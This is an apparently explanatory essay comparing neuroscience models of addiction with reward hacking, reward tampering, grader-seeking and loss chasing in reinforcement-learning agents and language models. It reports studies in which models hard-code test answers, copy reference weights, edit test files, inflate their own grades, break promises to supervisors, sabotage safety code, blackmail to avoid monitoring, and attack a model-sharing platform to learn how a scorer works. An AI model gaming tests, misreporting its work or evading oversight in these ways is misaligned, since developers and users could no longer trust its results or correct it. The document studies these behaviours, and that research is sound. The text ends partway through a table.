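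Researchers can test an artificial agent for Redish's fault by continuing to deliver the suspect reward long after the agent has had time to learn about it, and recording the prediction error each time. If the error shrinks to zero, the reward is merely large. If the error levels off above zero while the value keeps climbing, the agent has the fault. Ten visits would not be enough in the example, because the table's two columns are still identical at that point.

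Two ordinary situations can look like the fault even when the learning rule is sound. In the first, an agent earns a point at every step forever with a discount factor of 1. Its return is infinite, so its value estimate rises steadily. The test therefore needs a task that ends or a discount factor below 1. In the second, rewards are random, so errors continue after training. If a slot machine gives 10 points one time in ten, a fully trained agent has a positive error at each win and a negative error at each loss, and these average to zero. Gambling by people or language models involves no D, so it needs another explanation.

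Many language models are trained without any V to inflate, so a counterpart of D would have to appear in the term G − b. If the baseline b is the average score of a group of answers, and all of them score equally well, the update is zero no matter how high the scores are. A counterpart of D would have to keep pushing the model towards one kind of answer even when every answer in the group was already of that kind. Standard training methods have no such term, although a programming error could introduce one.

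### Do drugs abolish blocking?

Nobody can measure V directly in a rat, but blocking allows an indirect test. A rat ignores a second cue only if the reward no longer causes a prediction error, and in Redish's model a drug always causes one. With the numbers used above, the second cue would gain 0.05 in value on every pairing, so blocking should not occur when the reward is a drug.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine. One group heard a tone with each dose, and the other had no signal. Then both groups received cocaine with both the tone and a light. Dezfouli and colleagues recount that the light later worked as a reward in its own right only for the rats that had not already learned about the tone. The rats therefore showed normal blocking with cocaine, contrary to the prediction.

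Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) also found evidence against the model in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. If every dose adds value, as the model assumes, the remaining lever should have become more attractive despite the smaller doses. Redish concedes in his 2021 chapter that the results did not fit the model.

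Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argued that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Cocaine leaves more dopamine between neurons by blocking its removal, but it reduces the firing of dopamine neurons. Nicotine increases their bursts of firing, which supposedly carry δ.

In one experiment, 134 rats received either food pellets or nicotine infusions. For ten days, some rats received a light or tone with the reward, while the others received the light or tone at other times. For the next four days, a second cue accompanied every reward. The rats could then press two levers, one that briefly turned on the second cue and one that did nothing. A rat that had learned nothing about the second cue should press both levers equally often.

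When the reward was food, the rats made 69% of their presses on the working lever if the second cue had been their only reliable signal, and 59% if the first cue had already predicted the food. This reduced learning about the second cue is called blocking. When the reward was nicotine, the figures were 55% and 57%, so the first cue made no detectable difference.

The nicotine result is weaker than it looks. A separate test of whether food and nicotine differed did not reach the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.08). Also, neither group of nicotine rats pressed for the second cue clearly more than half the time, so they may have learned nothing about it, and there would then have been no learning to block.

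Jaffe and colleagues put more weight on the quarter of the rats that had responded most strongly to the first cue. Among those in which blocking should have occurred, the eight food rats scored 92% for the first cue and 66% for the second. The seven nicotine rats scored 91% and 74%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that the nicotine rats had escaped blocking, but seven animals are too few to show that a 17-point drop was due to chance. The analysis also included no strong responders to nicotine that had learned about the second cue without a competing cue, so it is unclear how high an unblocked score would have been.

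Redish says in his 2021 chapter that most rats showed normal blocking for nicotine and only the strong responders did not, as his model predicts. The results from Jaffe and colleagues were less clear-cut, since their nicotine rats as a whole showed no significant blocking. Redish's broader defence is more persuasive, because most animals that take drugs never lose control of their use, and a test on ordinary rats could miss a fault that only a minority develop. Some rats choose cocaine over a sweetener and will cross an electrified floor to get it. Testing whether these rats also fail to show blocking would be much better than sorting rats by their scores afterwards, but nobody had done it.

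The model has been better at predicting dopamine signals. Redish predicted that a trained animal would show a dopamine signal both at the cue and when it received the drug, whereas with a natural reward only the signal at the cue would remain. Researchers have since observed both signals in rats given cocaine, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine from the midbrain. This supports the idea that a drug-induced dopamine surge persists after learning, but the surge could persist without raising the drug's value each time.

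An engineer could use blocking to test an agent whose prediction errors are hidden. The test works only if the agent learns about each cue separately and adds the predictions together. A program that stores one value for every combination of cues would not respond to the second cue alone, whatever the reward, because that cue had never appeared by itself.

### Wanting without liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have a different theory of dopamine. They propose that it gives a reward or its cue "incentive salience", a power to attract that they call wanting, and that wanting is separate from liking, the pleasure of the reward. Redish's chapter describes the main evidence. Rats show recognizable facial expressions of pleasure and disgust, so Berridge and Robinson could measure enjoyment without relying on the animals' choices. Changing dopamine signals altered how strongly a reward reinforced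 behaviour but not the expressions, while changing opioid signals altered the expressions. Early studies of electrical brain stimulation had hinted at a similar separation, because the stimulation people would work hardest to get was not always the most pleasant.

Redish considers the incentive salience theory, in which dopamine sets the strength of wanting, close to his own. In his model, a state with a high stored value, V, attracts the agent whether or not anything in the agent corresponds to enjoyment, so V behaves like wanting. The theories differ in when dopamine acts. In Redish's model, a dopamine surge changes behaviour only by changing a stored value, which affects the next choice. If dopamine sets the strength of wanting directly, raising dopamine should make a familiar cue more attractive at once, before the animal has learned anything new.

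In a program, this second kind of fault would be a multiplier applied to a value when the agent chooses. For example, an agent might treat a stored value of 1 as 3 whenever a certain cue was in view. An engineer who checked only the stored values would miss the fault. An agent without a body could have this fault, but a standard agent could reproduce only the wanting half of the theory because it has no quantity that represents liking.

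A person who strongly wants something may still have a choice about whether to pursue it. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, accept that people have little direct control over their dopamine system, but argue that people may still control how it influences their actions. They compare this with perception, where people can't choose how things look to them but can often choose how to respond.

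### A rising threshold

Redish's model leaves natural rewards untouched. Long-term cocaine users, however, respond less to money and other ordinary rewards, and some studies suggest that cocaine makes animals more impulsive. Dezfouli and colleagues explain both changes by a rise in the level against which the brain measures reward. Their model keeps Redish's floor and subtracts this level, ρ, from the whole error:

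δ = max{r + V(s′) − Q(s, a) + D, D} − ρ

In a healthy learner, ρ is the average reward recently received per step. Each dose of the drug also slightly raises a second component of ρ, up to a maximum, and natural rewards slowly lower that component. Once ρ reaches D, the floor can no longer push the error above zero, so the drug's value stops growing. In the simulation, the value eventually declined. Because the value is finite, a fully expected dose can produce no error, and the model shows blocking with cocaine, as the rats did.

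The same rise in ρ makes the agent less willing to wait, because the model subtracts ρ from the reward for every step. Suppose an agent can have 3 points after one step or 10 points after five. If ρ is 1, the choices are worth 2 and 5, so the agent waits. If ρ is 2, they are worth 1 and 0, so it takes the smaller reward. The change in the reward signal makes the agent look like it has a short time horizon, so a test that varied only the delay would lead evaluators to attribute the problem to the wrong part of the agent.

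The slow rise in ρ also lets the drug's value build up over a long period. Early in the simulation, a shock before the reward kept the animal from pressing a lever for the drug, but after long use it no longer did. The shock still deterred presses for a natural reward, however long the animal had been receiving that reward. In much the same way, a cue that real rats associated with shock no longer stopped them from seeking cocaine after long use, but such a cue still stopped rats from seeking sugar. Dezfouli and colleagues admit that their model, like Redish's, cannot explain relapse after the animal has unlearned its drug seeking.

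The model does not require a body, because ρ is a number that an engineer could add to a program. An agent that compares rewards with their recent average already has part of the model. After a run of large rewards, ordinary ones will fall below that average for a while, but most agents lack the lasting rise.

### Tolerance and withdrawal

Homeostatic models are based on the body's tendency to keep its internal state steady. In a model by Vladimir Tsibulsky and Andrew Norman, a rat presses a lever whenever the cocaine in its body falls below a preferred level. If the body clears one unit a minute, a 5-unit dose lasts 5 minutes and a 10-unit dose lasts 10, so the rat presses half as often for the larger dose. A learner that only put a higher value on larger doses would not obviously slow down. Redish notes that the model is worse at explaining how drug taking changes when rats get longer access,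 and that later researchers added learning to address this.

Tolerance and withdrawal come from the body compensating for a drug's effects. In the opponent-process theory, which Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in 1974, a drug first causes a strong pleasant reaction and then an unpleasant one. With repeated use, the pleasant reaction weakens, which is tolerance, and the unpleasant one grows, which is withdrawal. The person then takes the drug mainly to feel normal. In some versions of the theory, the level the body tries to maintain also shifts, so a user who has stopped is always below it. In a model of nicotine addiction by Boris Gutkin, Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, long exposure also lowers dopamine until the brain can barely learn from anything else, so the old habit stays in place.

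These theories need a regulated body, or at least a substitute for one. For them to apply, an agent must have an internal quantity that drifts when the agent does nothing, a preferred level for that quantity, and actions that return it to that level. A robot that manages its own battery has all three, but a program that plays a board game or answers questions ordinarily has none. If such a program keeps returning to a reward, withdrawal is a poor explanation, because nothing inside the program gets worse while the reward is absent.

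### When the levels disagree

Many addicts say that taking the drug is a mistake and take it anyway. A single value that keeps growing does not explain this, because the judgement and the action would both depend on it. Keramati and Gutkin attribute the conflict to differences in value between levels of a hierarchy. A plan such as brewing tea is at the top, steps such as boiling water are below it, and individual movements are at the bottom. The top level learns fastest because it has the fewest steps to evaluate, and each lower level uses the value from the level above to correct its own.

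A drug adds an amount D each time its value passes from one level to the next one down, so its value at each level is higher by D than at the level above. In the simulation, Keramati and Gutkin added a punishment of 16 to food worth 10, which lowered its value to −6 at every level. If the drug's value at the top level is also −6 and D is 4, its values at the levels below settle at −2, 2, 6 and 10. The person then correctly judges the drug to be harmful but still has a strong preference for it at the lowest level of habit.

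In the model, the level with the most certain value estimates controls behaviour, and control shifts to lower levels with practice. Punishment can deter a new user because the upper levels still control behaviour. A long-term user may relapse after years of abstinence because the upper levels had regained control without erasing the values stored in the lower levels.

A study of rats during three weeks of cocaine use fits this account. Cues for the drug soon triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum, which Keramati and Gutkin associate with the upper levels. The cues triggered release in the dorsolateral striatum, which they link to habits, only after extensive training, and not at all if the researchers had damaged the ventral striatum on the same side of the brain. The simulation reproduced this pattern.

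Blocking provides a sharper test. All the values in the hierarchy eventually settle, so a well-trained animal should show blocking with a drug. After only moderate training, however, the upper levels will have finished learning but the lower ones will not, so a second cue should gain value as a habit even though the upper levels learn nothing about it. The same should happen with food, which makes the prediction easier to check.

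The model requires several levels of value but not a body, so an artificial agent in which a manager network sets goals for lower networks could develop the same fault if some error inflated each value as it passed down. The test for runaway growth would miss this fault because every prediction error would go to zero. To detect it, an engineer would have to compare the values at different levels.

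### The snake that ate drugs

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) tried to induce addiction in a program that played Snake. In this game, a snake moves around a grid eating seeds. Each seed makes it one square longer, and the game ends if it hits a wall or itself. The researchers added a drug that gave k times the reward of a seed but made the snake u squares longer. Eating the drug therefore gave a large immediate reward but made the rest of the game harder.

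The snake learned by Q-learning, a standard method that corrects the value of each action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Behzadan and colleagues counted the snake as addicted if eating a drug left it in a worse position than the alternative would have, but it valued the drug more highly anyway. Assuming that the alternative is a seed with reward R, this happens when the drug's extra reward outweighs the loss of position:

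(k − 1)R > γ(value after the seed − value after the drug)

The loss can't be more than the snake could earn from seeds, which on an 8 × 8 grid with a starting length of 4 is 60 seeds. Addiction is therefore certain if (k − 1)/γ is greater than 60. The researchers also required k to be smaller than u, so that filling the grid by eating drugs would earn less in total than filling it by eating seeds.

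They ran three versions with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 20 for each seed. In the first, the drug had no effect. In the second, it gave 1.5 times the reward of a seed and made the snake grow by four squares. In the third, it gave six times the reward of a seed and made the snake grow by eight squares. They repeated the training 20 times for each version, for up to 22,000 iterations, and then tested the snakes 100 times.

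The snakes with no active drug scored highest. The others settled at lower scores, and the third version did better than the second because its drug gave a larger reward. In both drug versions, the snakes ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These results are weak evidence of addiction, even by the researchers' own definition. They say the third version meets both of their conditions, but the first condition requires a quantity above 60, and with k = 6 that quantity is 5 ÷ 0.9, or about 5.6. Meeting the condition would take a k above 55. Because u has to be larger still, a single drug would then fill almost the entire grid. The snakes could have become addicted without meeting such a strict condition, but they hardly seem compelled if they eat equal numbers of seeds and drugs when the drug gives six times the reward. A simpler explanation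 for the lower scores is that longer snakes crash more easily. Behzadan and colleagues suspected that the snakes had got stuck on a mediocre strategy and that more exploration would fix it.

The definition is also too broad. An agent that gives up a good position for a large enough reward may be choosing well, like a chess player who sacrifices a piece to win the game. The snake's choice counts as harmful only because the researchers judge it by total score, whereas the snake discounts later rewards by 10% a step. If this discounting causes the behavior, the snake has a short time horizon, and a higher discount factor should fix the problem.

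The drug in Snake works differently from Redish's. Behzadan and colleagues describe his dopamine surge when they review his model, but their program includes neither the surge, D, nor the floor that keeps the prediction error from falling below D. Their drug is an ordinary reward of 20 × k points, which Q-learning can predict as well as any other. With k = 6, the snake learns to expect 120 points and the prediction error disappears.

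Using Redish's error whenever the snake eats a drug would be enough to put the real fault into the game. The value of eating drugs should then rise with every dose and never level off, even if the snake crashed immediately afterwards. The clearest demonstration would use a drug with no reward. An ordinary snake would have no reason to seek it, but a snake with Redish's error would eventually prefer it to seeds. The same comparison would work for any simulated agent that can find a drug, whether the drug is represented by a fruit or a floor tile.

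## Reward hacking and reward tampering compared with addiction

Most reward hacking resembles the snake's pursuit of its drug. An agent finds an unintended way to score well, and a sound learning rule reinforces that behavior. This can still look like addiction because the agent keeps pursuing a score that is no use to anyone. How closely the behavior resembles addiction depends on whether the fault is in the reward, the process that reports the reward, or the agent's own valuation.

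### Three explanations for the same failure

Suppose a language model has to write a function that sorts lists, and its reward is the share of ten tests that the function passes. Its attempts at a general sorting function pass two tests and earn 0.2. The model could instead write a function that recognizes the ten test lists and returns a memorized answer for each, which would earn 1. The scoring program would have worked as written, so the fault is in the reward, as it was for the boat that circled for points.

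The model could also edit the test file so that every test reports a pass. It would again earn 1, no matter how bad its function was. This is reward tampering. The older name, wireheading, comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats with electrodes in their brains compulsively stimulated themselves.

The tests and the report could also both be sound while an error in the learning rule raises the stored value of a bad attempt each time the model makes it. That value would eventually pass 1, the most any function can earn. Redish's model of addiction describes this kind of fault. With this fault, the model's prediction errors would stay positive, unlike those of a model that had cheated its way to a reward of 1.

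In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) count reward tampering as a type of reward hacking but separate it from other types because the remedy differs. Designers can fix a badly written reward by specifying it better, but to prevent tampering they have to build the system so that the agent cannot control the reward signal.

Redish's model predicts that a drug's value will grow without limit. People with addictions also tend to continue despite the cost, carry on after the drug has stopped giving them what it once did, and act against aims they state themselves. The three faults should differ on these marks:

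| Fault | Growth without limit | Persistence despite cost | Persistence after a correction | Acting against a stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited reward | No. Value stops at the highest score available | Only if the reward leaves the cost out | Only until retraining on the corrected reward changes the policy | Possible |
| Reward tampering | Only if the reported number has no maximum | Yes, if the agent can erase the penalty too | Yes, if the agent can overwrite the corrected score | Possible |
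| Faulty valuation | Yes, in Redish's model | Yes, once the inflated value exceeds the cost | Yes, while the fault keeps adding value | Possible |

Acting against a stated aim is the weakest evidence of a faulty valuation, because any of the three faults can cause it. It is also the sign that language models show most clearly.

### Exploits that models disown

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published some of the best-known evidence of reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. One task was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model while keeping the final weights almost the same. A model could cheat by copying the finished weights from the reference model and skipping the training. OpenAI's o3 cheated in almost every run. METR later asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no each time.

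*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints METR's comparison of prompts. The model hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and adding a request not to cheat did not change that rate. Asking it not to "reward hack" lowered the rate to 70%, while asking it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95%.

These answers resemble those of an addict who calls the drug a mistake and takes it anyway, but o3 was reporting the user's aim and did not say that it shared that aim. The behavior could also arise without any conflict inside the model. Its training may have rewarded passing tests in coding tasks and giving frank answers in conversation, and one policy can learn to do both. To show a real conflict, researchers would need evidence that the model has an aim of its own, that this aim guides its other actions, and that the cheating goes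 against it.

Threatening a penalty also reduced the cheating. In a replication of the script task, o3 cheated in all ten runs with the original prompt, but in only three of ten after the experimenter added that cheating would lead to disqualification. Twenty runs is a small sample, but the drop fits an exploit better than it fits addiction. A badly inflated value should outweigh a one-line threat, while an exploit should lose its appeal as soon as it no longer earns reward.

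METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

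Rogero's review, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives other figures from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode test. The coding company Cursor had another model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of software problems, and concluded that Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful runs. It is unclear whether more capable models hack more often, since hacking increases with capability on some benchmarks and decreases on at least one.

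Any agent should repeat a strategy that earns reward, so a high rate of reward hacking is not in itself a sign of addiction. Some apparent persistence can be explained the same way. When the Qwen team, which develops language models at Alibaba, blocked certain ways of reaching GitHub, its agents tried other commands. The blocks made the exploit harder, but an agent that got through would still have scored well. To test for persistence, the team would have had to leave the route open and stop rewarding its use.

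### Where the growth stops

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained the language model Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests that a correct program would fail. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by returning the answers the tests expected or by quitting before the tests ran. Quitting is close to tampering because it prevents the check, although it doesn't change the scoring program. The models that learned to hack ended up doing so almost every time.

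At that point the learning stops, because Jose and Stastny used group relative policy optimization, with the group's average score as the baseline b. If the model cheats on one of four answers, that answer scores 1 and the others score 0, so the average is 0.25 and G − b for the cheating answer is 0.75. If it cheats on all four, the average is 1 and G − b is zero for each, so nothing in this training acts like Redish's surge D.

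Something closer to runaway growth can happen across generations of models. Rogero describes OpenAI's account of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. The company had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned the creatures more, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models. The fixation can get worse in such a loop even if each model's learning rule is sound. Engineers can break the loop by removing those answers from the training data, but that wouldn't fix a faulty learning rule.

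### How hacking spreads to other misconduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learns to cheat on tests can begin to misbehave in other ways. They gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real production training that they knew a model could hack. Once the model had learned to hack, it also showed much more misconduct of other kinds in tests. For example, when they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. Training with human feedback made the model behave well in ordinary chats, but it still misbehaved in more complex tasks.

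Addiction can also lead to other misconduct that supports the habit, such as stealing to buy drugs. But sabotaging a safety project did not help Anthropic's model pass any coding test, so the model's misconduct needs a different explanation.

During training, MacDiarmid and colleagues told some models in the prompt that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. These models still hacked more than 99% of the time, but their other misconduct was 75–90% lower. Since they earned the same kind of reward for the same cheating, the amount of reward can't explain the difference. The spread from hacking to other misconduct seems to depend on whether the model learns hacking as a violation or as something its instructions allow. In Redish's equation, by contrast, the drug itself produces the surge D, regardless of what the user has been told about it.

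Jose and Stastny saw the same pattern in Llama. They averaged ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a monitoring system, or frame a colleague to expand its own role. In five training runs where the model learned to hack, it scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with inoculation prompting scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from the method. Rogero notes that its protection has gaps, so some misconduct may remain but appear only in particular contexts.

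Jose and Stastny then tried to change the model's opinion of hacking before training by teaching it from about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to speak well of hacking and kept doing so under hostile questioning. Yet after it learned to hack, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between hacking and bad behaviour. Along with o3's frank answers to METR, this suggests that a model's stated view of cheating is a poor predictor of what it will do.

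### Models that control their own reward

Tampering has been rarer than exploitation in experiments. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of increasingly serious exploits, starting with flattery of a user's political views, then gave it the chance to edit the code that computed its reward. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. It therefore generalized from flattery to tampering only weakly, even though the researchers had designed the series to encourage this.

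Africa and Ting made it much easier for a model to control its reward. They trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. The models trained for 500 rounds in each of three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on its reward. In the third, the model's grade was its reward. The last two conditions used the same request for a grade, so comparing them isolates the effect of controlling the reward.

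They also proved that inflating the grade is the best policy under some simple assumptions. Suppose that tampering is always available and always gives the maximum reward of 1, and that honest work gives at most r, which is less than 1. An agent that always tampers receives 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total. If it works honestly for one step and tampers from then on, the values compare as follows:

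Value of tampering now = 1 + γ/(1 − γ)

Value of working honestly now ≤ r + γ/(1 − γ)

Tampering is better by at least 1 − r. For example, with γ = 0.9 and r = 0.2, tampering is worth 10 and one honest step is worth at most 9.2.

The models inflated their grades. When Llama's grade for its own summaries was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. But models can be overconfident without any incentive. On summaries, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it did not, so controlling the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right, which shows that a model can inflate its grades and also learn the task.

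This is a mild form of tampering, because the designers set the training program to use whatever grade the model gave, so the model never had to break into anything. It could equally be called an exploit of a very badly written reward. Under either description, it doesn't resemble addiction much. The grade cannot exceed 1, so the value is capped too, and the model lost no reward by becoming less accurate, since its reward did not depend on accuracy. The comparison with addiction would be stronger if the models kept giving high grades long after those grades stopped earning reward, but Africa and Ting did not switch the trained models back to an external score.

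### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

A proof about the best policy doesn't show that training will find that policy. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning generally produces agents that do not have reward as their main goal. He began with policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, where reward affects only the size and direction of the weight update, α(G − b)∇ log π. The network need not receive the reward as an input or contain any representation of it.

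Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. While the robot tidies up, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward update strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish and pick it up. The update can strengthen a tendency to seek button presses only if that tendency was already partly influencing the robot's actions. By the time the robot understands the button, it already pursues tidy rooms. It can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to pursue button presses instead, so it has a reason not to press it.

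Turner argued that selecting agents for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for wanting anything that coincided with reward during training. If the robot earned reward only when rubbish reached the bin, it would earn just as much by wanting rubbish in the bin as by wanting reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for having many descendants, but few people make that their main aim.

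Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly. An agent that plans by searching for the action with the highest predicted reward does have reward as its goal, because its designers built it that way. Africa and Ting's proof would apply to such an agent if it planned well enough and knew that tampering was possible.

If Turner is right, a deployed language model has no reward to crave. It never learned to want reward, and developers usually leave its weights fixed, so no reward is changing it. This would rule out one popular picture of machine addiction, in which an AI system craves reward, but a fault like the one in Redish's model would still be possible. Human addicts crave heroin or nicotine, and most of them could not say what dopamine does. Redish's simulated agent likewise seeks the drug without any concept of the dopamine surge that raises the drug's value. A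 training error could similarly strengthen a habit in a language model without the model ever representing its reward.

Turner revised part of the argument in 2025. The robot in his original example had to learn about reward late in training, but a language model is trained on text about reward and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about how to score well can therefore occur early, and training can strengthen them. He now considers reward-seeking models more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to produce a model that mainly values the reward signal. He also argues that reports of reward hacking don't refute him, because a model that passes a test by memorizing the answers may not value the resulting score.

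### Models that reason about their graders

Evidence since then shows that some models do reason about how graders will score them. In March 2026, OpenAI described how this reasoning developed in o3 during a stage of capability-only training, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model explicitly recognized that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also became more likely to search its environment for a grading program. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase, because the increase also occurred in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

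A model might reason about a grader and still not act on that reasoning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what o3 believed. They made two copies of the same version of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. This opposition mattered because a model that learns only what the grader rewards might assume that everyone else wants the same thing.

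Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool in a coding task, although breaking the promise would let them finish. Early in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. Late in training, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

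Højmark and colleagues also varied preferences about harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Its choices between those other authorities changed much less, so it had not simply become more obedient to everyone. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, reversing the grader's preference changed the choice of coding style by 33 percentage points on average in the ordinary version, and by 86 in a version trained to reward hack.

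Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had each trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right target, but the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, such as avoiding retraining. Turner's claim concerns only the first kind. He proposed a stricter test, in which a model chooses between getting the reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but o3 gave an even one because it had seen that the grader rewarded even numbers. This is close to the choice Turner described, but Højmark and colleagues hand-picked the transcript, so it doesn't show how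 often models make that choice.

These results support reward-seeking better than they support addiction. A model whose promise-breaking falls from 87% to 9% when its beliefs change is adjusting its behaviour to the reward it expects, whereas an addict acting out of habit continues after the expected benefit has gone. The agents' motives in a real incident were also mixed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face mainly to learn how their scorer worked, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group find out.

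Safety training gives some evidence about whether such reasoning persists after developers change what they reward, but OpenAI's results varied by test. In an impossible coding task, the share of o3's runs with reasoning about graders or oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between late capability training and release. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, that share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had stopped this reasoning in the second test or had only stopped writing it down.

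Reasoning about graders is rare in actual use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations and in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its coding agent. A deployed model with fixed weights cannot learn from a missing reward as a person can, so its reasoning about a grader when nobody is grading it differs from the behavior of an addict who still seeks a drug that no longer works, though the two may look alike. To find out whether the tendency resists correction, developers would have to resume training with a reward that gives it no advantage and measure how long it lasts.

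## Loss chasing and desperation in language models

Repeated failures can change how a language model behaves within a single task, because each failure is added to its context. Researchers have studied this in models that lose money on a slot machine and models that repeatedly fail the same software test.

### Loss chasing in people

Gamblers chase losses when they keep playing, or raise their bets, to win back lost money. They may do this within a session or, as *Winning and losing in online gambling* notes, by returning another time. Chasing is a diagnostic criterion for problem gambling, but many other gamblers do it too. *Loss-Chasing, Alexithymia, and Impulsivity in a Gambling Task* cites research in which more than 75% of problem gamblers and about 60% of all gamblers chased. It also describes a laboratory game that players were bound to lose if they kept going, in which 70 of 203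 people played until they had no money left.

Chasing losses is dangerous because the bets grow as the money runs out. Suppose a slot machine pays three times the bet, so a $20 bet wins a profit of $40. A player who has lost $40 out of $100 can recover it with one $20 win, but that bet risks a third of the remaining money. If it loses, the player is $60 down and needs to bet $30 of the last $40. If that loses too, the player has $10 left and can't recover the $90 in one win.

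A gambler might chase losses simply to recover the money, or because of a mistaken belief about the odds. *Positive Illusions* describes the role of mistaken beliefs, with people continuing to gamble because they overestimate their skill or their chance of winning. A simulated roulette experiment in *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’* better fits the simple wish to recover money. People placed high bets more often as a losing streak grew longer, but their confidence did not change significantly.

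### Six models at a losing slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models $100 each to play a slot machine. The machine had a 30% chance of paying three times the bet, so every dollar bet lost 10 cents on average, and the best choice was not to play. Every bet was $10 in half of the games, while in the other half the model could bet between $5 and $100. Before each round, the model saw its balance and the results of earlier rounds, and it could stop at any point.

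The researchers could add five things to the basic prompt: a request to set a target, a request to maximise reward, a hint that the machine might have a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. They ran 50 games with each of the 32 possible combinations, for every model under both betting rules.

They then calculated three indicators from r, the bet divided by the balance:

- Betting aggression is the average of r over all rounds, with any value above 1 counted as 1.
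- Loss chasing is the average proportional rise in r from a losing round to the next bet, with any fall counted as zero.
- Extreme betting is the share of rounds in which r is at least 0.5.

Here is an invented game in which the player stops after five rounds:

| Round | Balance | Bet | r | Result | Rise in r since a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10 | 0.10 | Loss | None yet |
| 2 | $90 | $18 | 0.20 | Loss | 1.0 |
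| 3 | $72 | $36 | 0.50 | Win | 1.5 |
| 4 | $144 | $72 | 0.50 | Loss | Not counted, as round 3 was a win |
| 5 | $72 | $18 | 0.25 | Loss | 0, as r fell |

Betting aggression is 1.55 ÷ 5 = 0.31, loss chasing is 2.5 ÷ 3 = 0.83, and extreme betting is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The loss-chasing score can rise without any change in the bet. A player who bets $10 from a balance of $100, loses, and bets $10 again has raised r, the fraction of the balance bet, by 11%, because the balance is now $90. This explains why r rose by 10% after a single loss when the models could not change their bets. It rose by 58% when they could.

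Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets:

| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with free bets |
|---|---|---|
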